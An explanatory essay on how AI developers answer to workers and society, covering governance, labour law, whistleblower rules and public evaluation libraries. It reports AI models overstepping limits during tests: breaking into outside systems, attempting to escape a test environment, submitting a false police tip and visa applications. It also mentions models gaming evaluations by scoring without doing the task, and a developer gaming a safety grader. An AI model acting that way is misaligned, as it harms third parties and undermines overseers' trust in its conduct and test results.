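# Accountability of AI developers to workers and society: public evaluation libraries, shared risk information and the limits of voluntary commitments

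## What does it mean for an AI developer to be accountable?

An AI developer is a company that trains AI models; Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are among the best known. A deployer is an organisation that uses a model in its own work or products, such as an employer that uses one to sort job applications. Developers decide what to train a model for, how thoroughly to test it and when to release it. These decisions often affect people who had no say in them, such as a clerk whose job changes or a firm whose systems are attacked. A developer is accountable when it has to explain its decisions to somebody who can question it, judge it and impose consequences.

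A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its permitted limits. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

### The parts of the definition

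The definition comes from political science. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens called accountability "one of those golden concepts that no one can be against", and thought this made it nearly useless for analysis. He was writing about the European Union, whose critics complained of accountability deficits without a settled way to establish whether one existed. Under the narrow test he proposed, an actor is accountable if it has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum is the person or body to whom the actor owes the account. If any of these conditions is missing, Bovens would not count the relationship as accountability, however open or well-meaning the actor is.

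The obligation to give an account can be formal, as when a court summons an official, but it can also be informal or even self-imposed, as in Bovens's example of voluntary audits. A company's promise to let outsiders examine it can therefore count. But the actor must feel obliged to come forward and must not be free to give whatever account it likes. A promise that the company can later rewrite meets that condition rather weakly.

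Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, since some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens insists that consequences must at least be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information. They need not be fines, since having to explain oneself in front of television cameras or losing one's reputation also counts. The forum does not have to impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman can often only expose a failing, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. This matters for AI because the people who test models usually have no power to punish anyone.

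Transparency is only part of accountability, though people often mistake one for the other. Bovens divides the giving of an account into informing, debating and judging, and a company that publishes a report has done only the informing. OpenAI's response to a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, illustrates the difference. An 18-year-old killed eight people there in February 2026. Months earlier, OpenAI's systems had flagged her ChatGPT account, and staff had banned it without telling the police. OpenAI now says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. In CIVICUS's interview *Without legal requirements, safeguards depend largely on each company's policies* (2026), the researcher Caio Machado objected that the figure gives little information about how many credible threats the company missed, how often it flagged users wrongly or what happened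 after the referrals. Unlike someone who only reads the figure, a forum could question OpenAI about these matters and press for answers.

Responsibility is closer in meaning to accountability. *New Forms of Accountability and EU-Governance* (Bovens, 2007) notes that Dutch has separate words for the two, *verantwoordelijkheid* and *verantwoording*, both derived from the verb for answering. The practical difference is that responsibility needs no second party. A developer's managers can take their duties seriously and act well even if nobody outside the company can question them.

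Legal liability, meaning exposure to a court's penalty or an order to pay compensation, is one of several kinds of consequence. Bovens regards legal accountability as the least ambiguous type because courts work from detailed legal standards. But a company may settle a lawsuit out of court for a large sum without explaining anything, and a chief executive who resigns after a hostile hearing has faced consequences without any liability. Consultation may give people influence over a decision, but it also falls outside the definition, because it happens before the decision and the account Bovens has in mind comes afterwards.

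### Who could hold a developer to account?

Bovens had public bodies in mind, and a company differs from them in that no voter delegated any authority to it. This is less of an obstacle than it looks. Courts did not appoint the officials they try, and Bovens accepts plenty of forums that never gave the actor its job. For an AI developer the main candidates are these:

| Forum | What it can learn | What it can do |
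|---|---|---|
| Staff | Test results, plans and internal arguments, as far as their access goes | Object, resign, or alert someone outside |
| Board | What executives bring to it, and more if it asks | Dismiss the chief executive, block a decision |
| Investors | Accounts and risk statements; private briefings for large holders | Withhold money, vote their shares, sue directors |
| Customers, including deployers | Documentation, contract terms, their own tests | Change supplier, claim under the contract |
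| Affected workers | Mostly what their employer tells them | Bargain or strike against the employer; little direct hold on the developer |
| The public | Published reports and press coverage | Criticise, boycott, vote for stricter law |
| Regulators | Whatever the law lets them demand | Investigate, order changes, impose fines where they have the power |
| Courts | Documents and testimony, once somebody sues | Award damages, order or forbid conduct |

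The people who know the most tend to have the least power to act. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege that some OpenAI staff recommended alerting the Canadian police and that company leaders overruled them. If so, the staff had the information in time but could not get the company to act on it. The province of British Columbia had the power to sue, and did, but it lacked information. According to CIVICUS, it obtained the shooter's chat logs only through the lawsuit, after OpenAI had initially refused to share them. OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents.

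Those two authorities illustrate what Bovens calls the problem of many eyes, in which several forums judge the same conduct by different criteria. The government of British Columbia is suing OpenAI for failing to warn the police about a user, while the privacy commissioner is examining how the company handled personal information. If a developer reported every alarming conversation to the police, it would satisfy the government, but the commissioner might well object.

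Forums, in turn, face the problem of many hands, because outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what to a bad result. With AI, the contributors may work for different firms, with one training the model, another building the test environment and a third writing the instructions. Bovens lists four ways to assign responsibility. The simplest is to treat the organisation as a single actor and leave it to sort out the blame internally, as courts and regulators often do. He thinks it fairer to judge individuals by what each of them contributed, but outsiders need to know a lot about the organisation's inner workings to do that.

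Bovens doubted whether social forums, such as interest groups and the general public, provide full accountability. He left this as an empirical question, since these forums often cannot pass judgement or impose sanctions. Affected workers and the general public are in much the same position towards an AI developer.

### Are staff and a board enough?

A developer might reply that it already has internal forums and that its founding documents bind it to a public purpose. Lévesque (2026) examined that reply for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, which compares three companies that all profess to benefit humanity. Google belongs to an ordinary for-profit corporation. OpenAI began as a non-profit, became a hybrid that capped investors' profits, and is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a social objective written into its charter.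 Anthropic combines a public benefit corporation with a trust that is supposed to look after its long-term mission.

Lévesque, who teaches law at Queen's University in Canada, concludes that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve tensions in favour of financial interest. In her account, training and running models costs more every year, so the companies have to keep raising money from investors who expect a return. She cites Anthropic's own share-offering documents, which show an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. A company in that position has to put satisfying its investors ahead of satisfying most of the forums in the table.

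The comparison covers only three companies, and all of them need enormous amounts of capital. Her conclusion is therefore consistent with structure making no difference, or with it making some difference that the need for money usually outweighs.

There is a case for the second view. Under Delaware law, the directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' returns against the stated benefit and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, which gives a board legal justification for turning down revenue. In November 2023, the non-profit board that controlled OpenAI used its powers to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, which its investors had not asked for. Companies also change their practices without being ordered to. After Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*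 described a new classifier that detects a model's attempts to escape a testing environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

This is evidence that internal governance can restrain a company, but much weaker evidence that the company answers to anyone outside. Altman was back within five days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave, so one internal forum overturned the judgement of another and the public had no part in it. Under Delaware law, only shareholders above a minimum holding can enforce the balancing duty, so the clerk whose job has changed cannot sue under it. Anthropic decided for itself what had gone wrong with the classifier and how to fix it. Even there, an outsider was useful. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) records that the company's first search missed one of the four break-ins, and that the transcripts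 containing it came to light while staff were assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

A smaller case shows how the definition applies in practice. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks and perform them on randomly selected web pages. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, not a frontier model, and Anthropic was both its developer and its deployer here because it was using the model in its own work. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. The model filled in the form, writing "I may have information regarding this case" and claiming to recall someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. It left the name and contact fields empty. According to Anthropic's report, excerpted at length in Slashdot's *Claude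 Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade the model to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms.

The site's records listed the tip as spam, and it never went forward for investigation. Anthropic classes the behaviour as submitting a sensitive form when the model should not have, which makes it an incident. In terms of harm, it was a near miss, thanks to the site that received the tip.

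The police had the clearest claim to an explanation, since the site was theirs. The victim's relatives arguably had a claim too, and the department referred to "real victims, grieving families and investigators working to secure answers" in a statement in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Neither could have asked for an explanation, because the police did not know anything had happened. Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). This was 81 days after the event, though press reports put the delay at two months. Authorities criticised the company for the delay.

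The public received an account two days after the police did, in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company presented this as part of an effort to report more often on how its models behave. It withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and it gave less detail than it otherwise would have. It also assessed its own conduct and reported "minimal real-world impact". That seems fair for the Philadelphia tip, since the police confirmed from their own records what happened to it, but readers have to take the company's word for the cases involving unnamed organisations.

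*AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026) reported that police officials questioned Anthropic's representatives in a private meeting. The department then gave its judgement publicly, saying that technology companies must take all appropriate steps to keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. It could do little more, since a city police force does not regulate AI testing. Anthropic chose the remedies itself. It stopped running some public evaluations, moved others offline and built a tool to block such behaviour. In the company's tests, the tool blocked every case in the report, though success on known cases is modest evidence that it will block new ones.

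On the day the report came out, a more powerful forum intervened. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, was now requiring AI companies to report and remedy security incidents, ten days after companies had signed a voluntary accord with the president. The main cause was an incident other than the murder tip. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traced the task force's move to an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications to the State Department while under test. The department processed none of the 20 applications, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

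The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But Aydogan noted that its initial statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, and a White House has many informal ways to make life difficult for a company, so the mandate may still have some force. Even so, a developer that discovered another false tip the next morning would have had to guess what the consequences of keeping quiet might be.

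## What would accountability to workers involve?

An AI developer affects three groups of workers who have little in common. Some are its own employees. Others label training data or moderate content for it, usually through an outsourcing firm or as freelancers. By far the largest group work for companies that adopt AI, and most of them have never had contact with the developer.

### What each group risks, knows and can do

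A developer's staff are the best informed, but they usually lack permission to repeat what they know. Someone who takes a concern outside the company may lose their job and valuable shares in retaliation. AI is also changing their work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) reported in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that the company had been hiring for a smaller share of junior technical positions. By August, its interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Staff have real power when they act together, much more than a lone safety researcher with an unwelcome test result. In 2023, OpenAI's staff got their chief executive back by threatening to leave.

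Data labellers write or grade example answers, and tag violent or abusive text so that a model can learn to recognise it. As with content moderators, much of the harm to them comes from the work itself. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya employed by Sama, an outsourcing firm, took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling text for OpenAI, some of which described child sexual abuse. Labellers often do not know which product their work goes into or what the developer pays the intermediary. Their position is probably the weakest of all, because they can complain to the intermediary but the developer can switch to another one.

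Workers at firms that adopt AI may lose their jobs, earn less, or be monitored and disciplined by software. A clerk may know that the firm has bought a new system, but not how often it makes mistakes, what the next version will be able to do, or how many other firms have stopped hiring clerks since buying it. The developer knows at least some of this. A clerk with a union can bargain with the employer, but has no contract with the developer and buys nothing from it.

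### What unions and their allies ask for

The AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (15 October 2025), a set of eight principles, is the fullest statement of what organised workers in the United States want. The AFL-CIO is the country's largest labour federation, with 63 unions and nearly 15 million workers by its own count. Most of the principles concern employers. The federation wants employers to negotiate before introducing AI, give proper notice of job cuts, tell workers what data they collect, have a human review automated decisions about pay, discipline or dismissal, and let workers appeal against those decisions. None of the principles mentions the people who label data.

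One principle calls for worker voice in AI research and development. The AFL-CIO argues that workers know what a job needs day to day better than "a distant engineer", and that ignoring them produces botched technology. But the federation wants union involvement to be required only where public money pays for the research. Private investors and customers pay for most of the work on frontier models, so a developer could train one without involving a union and still comply with the principle. The federation's demand on government purchasing might have more effect. It wants public agencies to negotiate with their workforce, early in development, before they adopt any AI tool that affects work. A developer that hoped to sell to those agencies would have a commercial reason to listen to workers.

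Giving workers a say in research is consultation, not accountability in Bovens's sense, but it could help them hold developers to account later. A union that had seen the design and the early tests would know what to ask when the product went wrong.

The federation's demand for transparency comes closer to the definition. The federation wants easy-to-understand explanations of automated decisions, and a right for workers to overrule an AI system on their professional judgement without being punished, especially where lives are at stake. It also wants AI companies as well as employers to be legally liable, with "significant financial penalties" that would deter harm and pay for remedies. Together, these measures would give workers an explanation of a decision and a chance to contest it, and would create consequences for employers and AI companies. The principles leave open how to divide liability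 between the two. If a warehouse used a general-purpose model to choose whom to dismiss, against the developer's terms of use, it is not obvious how much the developer should pay.

In spring 2026, the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that works closely with unions, led a group of 40 organisations in writing to Congress. Two more signed afterwards, according to its *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). The signatories include the Future of Life Institute, which is better known for warning about catastrophic risks from AI. They want federal law to set minimum protections for workers that states can exceed. They were responding to a December 2025 executive order against state AI laws and a White House plan for Congress to restrict such laws.

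The letter is mostly about what employers do with AI. It mentions AI companies chiefly as lobbyists who want to stop states from legislating. The signatories praise bills on civil rights, workplace surveillance and better labour-market data, but do not propose a specific duty for developers. That omission is understandable in a letter meant to hold together a wide coalition, but it leaves others to work out most of what developers should do.

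### How far does collective bargaining reach?

American labour law obliges an employer to bargain with a union that represents its own employees, and unions have already used this duty to win some protections. The Culinary Workers Union's contracts require casinos to warn workers before introducing new technology, an example that Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, cited in Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026). In 2023, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA won a rule that studios must get an actor's consent, and pay the actor, before using AI to replicate the actor's image. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published in November 2026, also lists limits on surveillance and protections against displacement among unions' gains.

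Employers negotiate for flexibility in return, and some want clauses that confirm management's right to make decisions about technology. Adam Forman, a lawyer at a firm that advises employers, told Bloomberg Government that employers with such clauses would still have to give the union notice and discuss the effects. Most American workers lack even those protections, since only about 10% belong to a union. Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, complained that without legislation unions have to proceed "contract by contract, court by court".

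None of this obliges the developer to negotiate with workers. The Culinary Workers can ask a casino what it plans to install, but they cannot make the company that trained the model hand over its test results or postpone a release. Unions can influence developers only indirectly. Developers need material to train on, and journalists' unions have won advance notice when a publisher wants to license their work for training. A union could also press an employer to buy only from developers that disclose certain information. This might work if the employer is a hospital chain or a state government, but a small firm has little influence over a supplier with thousands of other customers.

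Labellers who bargain with an outsourcing firm face the same limit. Of the three groups, only the developer's own employees could bargain with the developer directly, if they formed a union.

Some unions have dealt with a developer directly, but on a different subject. Bomey (2026) reported in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* that unions representing electrical workers and plumbers formed a partnership with OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone to fight moratoriums on building data centres, which bring their members work. The Teamsters, who represent many drivers, want to keep robotaxis and driverless trucks off the road unless a human safety operator is on board. The AFL-CIO is lobbying states to restrict workplace surveillance and to stop AI from making health-care decisions without human oversight.

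Each of these unions is doing its job by looking after its own members, so "labour" is not a single forum to which a developer could give an account. Arthur Wheaton, who directs labour studies at a Cornell University centre in Buffalo, told Bomey that when unions disagree about technology, "One loses, the other might gain." A developer can point to electricians' support while truck drivers are demanding limits on its industry. Building-trades unions that depend on data-centre contracts may also be reluctant to question the company behind those contracts about clerical jobs.

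### What happens when staff go to outsiders?

If outsiders cannot demand information from a developer, they may have to get it from an insider. A whistleblower is a worker who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone with the power to act on it. Whistleblower laws make reporting less risky by forbidding employers to retaliate. These laws matter most to a developer's own staff, but other people depend on what the staff disclose.

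California has the most developed rules for AI. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It bars employers from using contracts or policies to stop the staff it covers from making protected reports, a point that Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) sets out. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal think tank, describes two levels of protection:

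- Any employee can report a violation of the law, including of SB 53 itself. Examples are a developer's false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, or its failure to report a critical safety incident within 15 days.
- Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents can also report a catastrophic danger when nobody has broken a law. It is not clear how many people this covers. On a broad reading it might include everyone who works on information security.

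The act protects employees who report catastrophic danger to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them or a colleague with the power to investigate. It does not explicitly protect employees who go to the press or the public, even when the danger is imminent. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, update the reporting employee monthly and brief their boards every quarter.

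A "catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The Tumbler Ridge shooting, which killed eight people, would fall far below this threshold. If the alleged dispute between OpenAI's staff and leaders over calling the police happened today, an employee who went to the authorities would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking but not reports of danger alone.

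Jobs are even further from SB 53's scope. An economist at a developer might see internal tests suggesting that the next model could do most of a call centre's work. The act would not protect the economist for warning the state's labour department unless the company had also broken the law.

The act does not protect contractors. Lawmakers removed them from the bill, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. This excludes many labellers, as well as outside specialists whom developers often hire to look for dangerous behaviour in their models. The act does not protect staff at external evaluators either. LawAI notes that some long-term contractors might persuade a court that they are employees, but few would want to risk being sacked to find out.

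Penalties are small too. The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for breaking the whistleblower rules, whereas other violations of SB 53 carry penalties of up to $1 million. A large developer under the act has annual revenue above $500 million. A lawsuit by the employee is probably a stronger deterrent. A court can award damages and order the employer to stop retaliating, and an employee who wins can also recover attorney's fees.

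The main federal proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which three senators from each party introduced in May 2025. According to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, the sponsor proposed the bill because AI companies allegedly use severance and nondisclosure agreements that discourage staff from approaching the federal government. The bill would let people who build and test AI take warnings to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. If the employer retaliated, they could get their jobs back with double the pay they had lost.

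Twenty-two groups wrote in support of the bill, but Legisletter's *S. 1792*, updated in June 2026, still showed it in the Senate committee where it was referred the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

### What do developers tell the public about jobs?

Developers publish some information about work voluntarily. Anthropic's Economic Index is the best-known example, and its public data page covers every US state and hundreds of occupations. The company samples conversations with its Claude models, uses automated classifiers to identify each conversation's task, and matches the task to the occupation that normally performs it. If somebody asks Claude to reconcile two ledgers, for instance, the index might assign the conversation to bookkeeping. Researchers can then estimate how much of an occupation's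 work people are already doing with Claude. Earlier researchers mostly had to guess from job descriptions what AI might be able to do.

The method identifies tasks, not the people doing them. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) that it cannot conclusively identify users' jobs. OpenAI's research suggests that this is a serious limitation. In *Work at the Frontier*, Chin and Richmond (2026) found that 43.5% of ChatGPT messages about occupation-specific tasks concerned a task historically associated with an occupation other than the user's. If a marketing manager writes a small program with AI, the data may therefore suggest that AI is doing programmers' work. That may be true if the firm would otherwise have paid a programmer, but perhaps nobody would have written the program.

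Anthropic also surveys its users, and linked about 9,700 responses to the respondents' usage. Over a third of respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. People in computing and mathematical jobs made up roughly 30% of the sample, compared with 4% of US employment, and the company left out infrequent users. A survey like this will tend to miss people who have lost both their jobs and their work accounts.

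Usage data can show where AI is spreading and which tasks people give it, but not whether an employer cut a job or decided not to advertise one. To find that out, researchers have to combine usage data with employment records or ask employers, and studies of both kinds appeared in 2026.

Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, matched Anthropic's usage data to 321 occupations and tracked their pay and employment from 2015 to 2025. They compared changes after 2023 in the occupations with the heaviest AI use with changes in the rest. They found no detectable effect on employment but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in the heavy-use occupations. The decline was 10.7% for the bottom quarter of earners and not significant for top earners. They conclude that firms are taking the gains from AI through lower pay rather than job cuts.

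Employees of Apollo, an investment firm, wrote the study. Pay at the bottom of the American labour market rose unusually fast after the pandemic and then cooled, so AI may not fully explain a slowdown concentrated among low earners after 2023. The study also stops in 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economists conducted 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring. They were customers talking to their supplier, so they may have been reluctant to disclose mass layoffs. But the pattern matches what Wilmers and colleagues found inside Anthropic, where the share of junior technical hiring fell.

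It is also compatible with Apollo's result, because when a firm stops hiring juniors, its workforce shrinks only as fast as people leave, and total employment in an occupation may hardly change for a year or two. If reduced hiring is the main effect, much of the protection that unions have won will not cover it. A contract can require notice before a layoff, but that does not help a graduate who never gets an interview and has no union to complain to.

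Developers know which firms use their models and how heavily, and governments hold payroll records showing how many people those firms employ. Linking these records would give better evidence of how AI affects employment. Statistical agencies already handle confidential data of this kind, so privacy need not rule it out.

The promise that developers made in New Delhi falls well short of that. At India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments with four Indian firms, as Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* reported. One of the two commitments was about testing AI in more languages and cultures. The other was to publish "statistical insights" from anonymised and aggregated usage data, either directly or through international collaborations, according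 to Kumar (2026), in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?*

India's technology minister said the data would support policymaking on "jobs, skills, and economic transformation", but the companies did not promise to report layoffs or hiring. In his speech, transcribed in Digital Watch Observatory's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), he gave no deadline and named nobody to check what the companies publish. Aggregated figures also cannot be matched to the payrolls of particular firms. Anthropic was already publishing its index, so it could meet the commitment by continuing to do so.

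Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long argued for AI regulation, told Nolan that having any commitments at all was a good sign, and that he hoped they would lead to binding international agreements (*India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). The next prominent pledge on work, the G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (September 2026), was no stricter. Its signatories invest voluntarily in training, much as AI companies promised the White House in 2023, and are not asked for data on jobs.

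### Don't employers decide on layoffs?

A developer can object that it is the wrong company to hold accountable, because it sells a tool and the employer decides whether to use it to cut staff, take on more work or shorten the working week. This objection has considerable merit. Anthropic's interviewees said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it, which only an employer can do. The employer also knows its own finances and has legal duties to its workers. If one developer refused to sell to a firm that was planning redundancies, the firm could probably buy a similar model from another.

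The objection is weaker where replacing workers is the point of the product. Peter Finn of the Teamsters told Bomey that robotaxi technology is "designed to get rid of the driver". The companies that build these vehicles reply that the vehicles will save lives once they are safer than human drivers, and that trucking is a dangerous job. The companies may be right, but they are defending a decision that developers made and can fairly be asked to explain.

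Developers also know that their decisions may affect pay and employment on a large scale. In Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, a model of the US economy in 2030, unemployment stays within its historical range even if AI doubles the normal rate of growth. If growth is faster than ever before, knowledge workers face worse pay and job prospects, although society as a whole is far richer. A company that publishes these scenarios while trying to build more capable models cannot plausibly deny some responsibility for the effects on workers.

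Bovens's preference for judging each contributor separately fits this case. The employer should answer for the layoff, and the developer for what it built, what it told customers the product could do and what it knew about the likely effects. The clerk would then be able to find out from the developer how reliable the system is and what has happened at other firms that adopted it, and use that information in an argument with the employer.

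## What is a public evaluation library, and how does it work?

A public evaluation library is an open, maintained collection of evaluations that outsiders can inspect and run. It could give a clerk who wants to dispute what a new AI system can do evidence that does not rest on the developer's word. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, the launch notice for one such library, Allaire complained that organisations had been writing their own versions of the same tests in isolation, which duplicated work and left little room for peer review.

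The two best-developed public evaluation libraries are Inspect Evals and AILuminate. Inspect Evals is the more open, since anyone can download and run its tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, started it in 2024 with Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre. MLCommons, an industry association, runs AILuminate, which grades chatbots using questions that MLCommons mostly keeps private.

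### What does an entry contain?

An entry in Inspect Evals is a small computer program. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Tasks*, it needs at least three components:

- The dataset holds the tasks, such as exam questions or faulty programs to repair.
- The solver controls how the model attempts each task. It contains the instructions and any tools the model may use, such as a command line.
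- The scorer decides whether the attempt succeeded. It may look for a correct answer in the model's output or ask a second model to judge.

In a simple hacking exercise, for instance, the model has to find text hidden in a computer system. The solver gives the model a command line and the programming language Python, and stops any command that runs for more than 180 seconds. The scorer then checks whether the model's answer includes the hidden text.

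Inspect AI, a free program from the same institute, runs the test. It sends the tasks to the model, runs any code the model writes in a sealed-off environment, and keeps a log. The log records the settings and the versions of the test and software. A second person can export those settings to a file and repeat the run from that file.

Version numbers matter because a score can change when the model has not. MLE-bench, a test built from 75 machine-learning competitions, went from version 3-A to 4-B in February 2026, when the maintainers raised the time limit for each task to six minutes. The number goes up when a change could affect scores, and the letter changes when a change affects only how users call the test. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* gives an illustration in which GPT-5, tested on the newer version, beats GPT-4o, an older model tested on the older version,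 by about five points. The extra time might account for some or all of the gain, and somebody would have to pay to run both models on the same version to find out. A journalist comparing this year's score with last year's should check that the versions match before reporting progress.

### One test from submission to rerun

GDPval is the entry closest to workers' concerns. OpenAI created it to measure how well models do real work in 44 occupations. Experienced professionals based its 1,320 tasks on work they had produced on the job, such as legal briefs and nursing care plans, and OpenAI published 220 of them. In the main measure used in *GDPval* (2025), human experts compare a model's work with a professional's.

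When contributors added GDPval to Inspect Evals in 2025, the library still reviewed new tests before accepting them. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes the process. Volunteers in organised groups first wrote a plan for a project manager and a fellow volunteer to review. They then adapted the test and checked one another's work in pairs. All contributions, from these groups or anyone else, went through automated software checks. Reviewers also read the logs to make sure that a model or a person could complete the tasks, because a broken tool can make a capable model score poorly.

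As the last step, contributors ran a leading model and compared its score with the published one, aiming for a difference of no more than 5%. To save money, they often used a random sample of the tasks, capped at $100 or 10–20% of the data. Abbas and colleagues report that larger differences were fairly common because researchers often fail to publish their exact settings.

GDPval produced a large gap between the library's score and OpenAI's. Contributors ran GPT-5 at low reasoning effort and submitted its work to OpenAI's automated grader, which gave it 47.3%, plus or minus 6.2 points. OpenAI's own leaderboard gave 31.9% counting only the tasks where the model beat the professional, or 34.6% including ties. Inspect Evals' *GDPval* records both sets of figures but does not explain the gap. The contributors had to replace one of OpenAI's own tools with ordinary programming tools, which may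 have contributed. The grader may also have contributed, because it was an AI system rather than a panel of experts and was built on GPT-5, the model being tested.

The library published both the mismatch and the settings. This is arguably more useful than a matching score would have been, because outsiders can see that a figure of 47% or 32% depends heavily on who ran the test and how. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), government evaluators similarly recommend sharing enough detail for results to be "understood, trusted, and used responsibly".

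Anybody can now repeat the exercise. They install the library, type one command naming the test and a model, and pay the model's provider for the usage. Grading the results is harder. By default, users upload the model's work to Hugging Face, a public site for AI models and data, and ask OpenAI to grade it through a form on OpenAI's website. They can write their own grader, but its scores would be hard to compare with OpenAI's. A nurses' union checking OpenAI's claims about nursing could read the published tasks, but it would probably end up asking OpenAI to grade the answers.

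Since 8 May 2026, contributors have had to keep the code for a new test in their own repository and submit a short file that points to it, according to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*. The library lists the test with installation instructions. Under the old rules in Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist*, a contributor had to supply a report on whether the test measured what it was supposed to measure, and a maintainer had to approve the code. Most quality checks now provide information for users and do not block a submission.

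The maintainers made the change because a single package had become too hard to keep stable and full checks on every submission discouraged people from contributing. They are considering minimum standards, but for now a listing does not guarantee that a test is good.

### Who maintains Inspect Evals, and who uses it?

The library had more than 70 evaluations in mid-2025 and more than 120 by May 2026. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains it and released a new version on 23 November 2026. Only contributors whom the maintainers have approved in advance can propose changes to the code, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026). Anyone else can report a fault and upload logs that demonstrate it. The maintainers then decide how serious the fault is.

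Users of Inspect Evals include the UK institute, its American counterpart CAISI, METR and the research organisation RAND. Some use it to test models before their release. CAISI based its version of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, on the library's version, so an error in the library could have spread to a government's assessment.

The library's budget was very small given those uses. In its funding request, Arcadia Impact, which then managed the project, expected £53,000 from the UK institute for September to November 2025, enough for the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff. The team had asked for three. Users had complained that they could not rely on some of the tests and had to repeat the checks themselves. Some tests crashed, and others failed silently, for example when a model found a way to score points without doing the task. Donors gave Arcadia Impact the additional $50,000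 it requested. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, thought a large funder should give the library hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars.

A government and philanthropies provided most of the library's funding, which helps it stay independent of AI developers. It was not fully separate from developers, since one of its part-time engineers was also working under contract for Anthropic.

### How does AILuminate grade a chatbot?

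AILuminate measures how often a chatbot gives harmful responses to malicious or vulnerable users. Its twelve hazard categories include violent crime, suicide and self-harm, privacy, defamation, and unqualified medical or legal advice. Some prompts imitate a user who asks outright for something dangerous, and others imitate one who knows a few tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher.

Version 1.0 had 24,000 English prompts, split equally between a practice set for developers and an official set for grading. Only a tenth of the 12,000 practice prompts are free to download, and MLCommons supplies the rest on request, according to Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*. MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* nevertheless calls the whole practice set public. The official set is a held-out test, which MLCommons keeps secret so that developers cannot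 train models on it. MLCommons also has prompts in reserve, which it can swap in to see whether a chatbot does worse on questions that are new to it.

A group of AI models labels each response as acceptable or not, and people check a small sample. MLCommons does not reveal which models it uses or how it combines their labels. A developer who knew this could use the same models as a filter on its chatbot and get a perfect score without making the chatbot perfectly safe.

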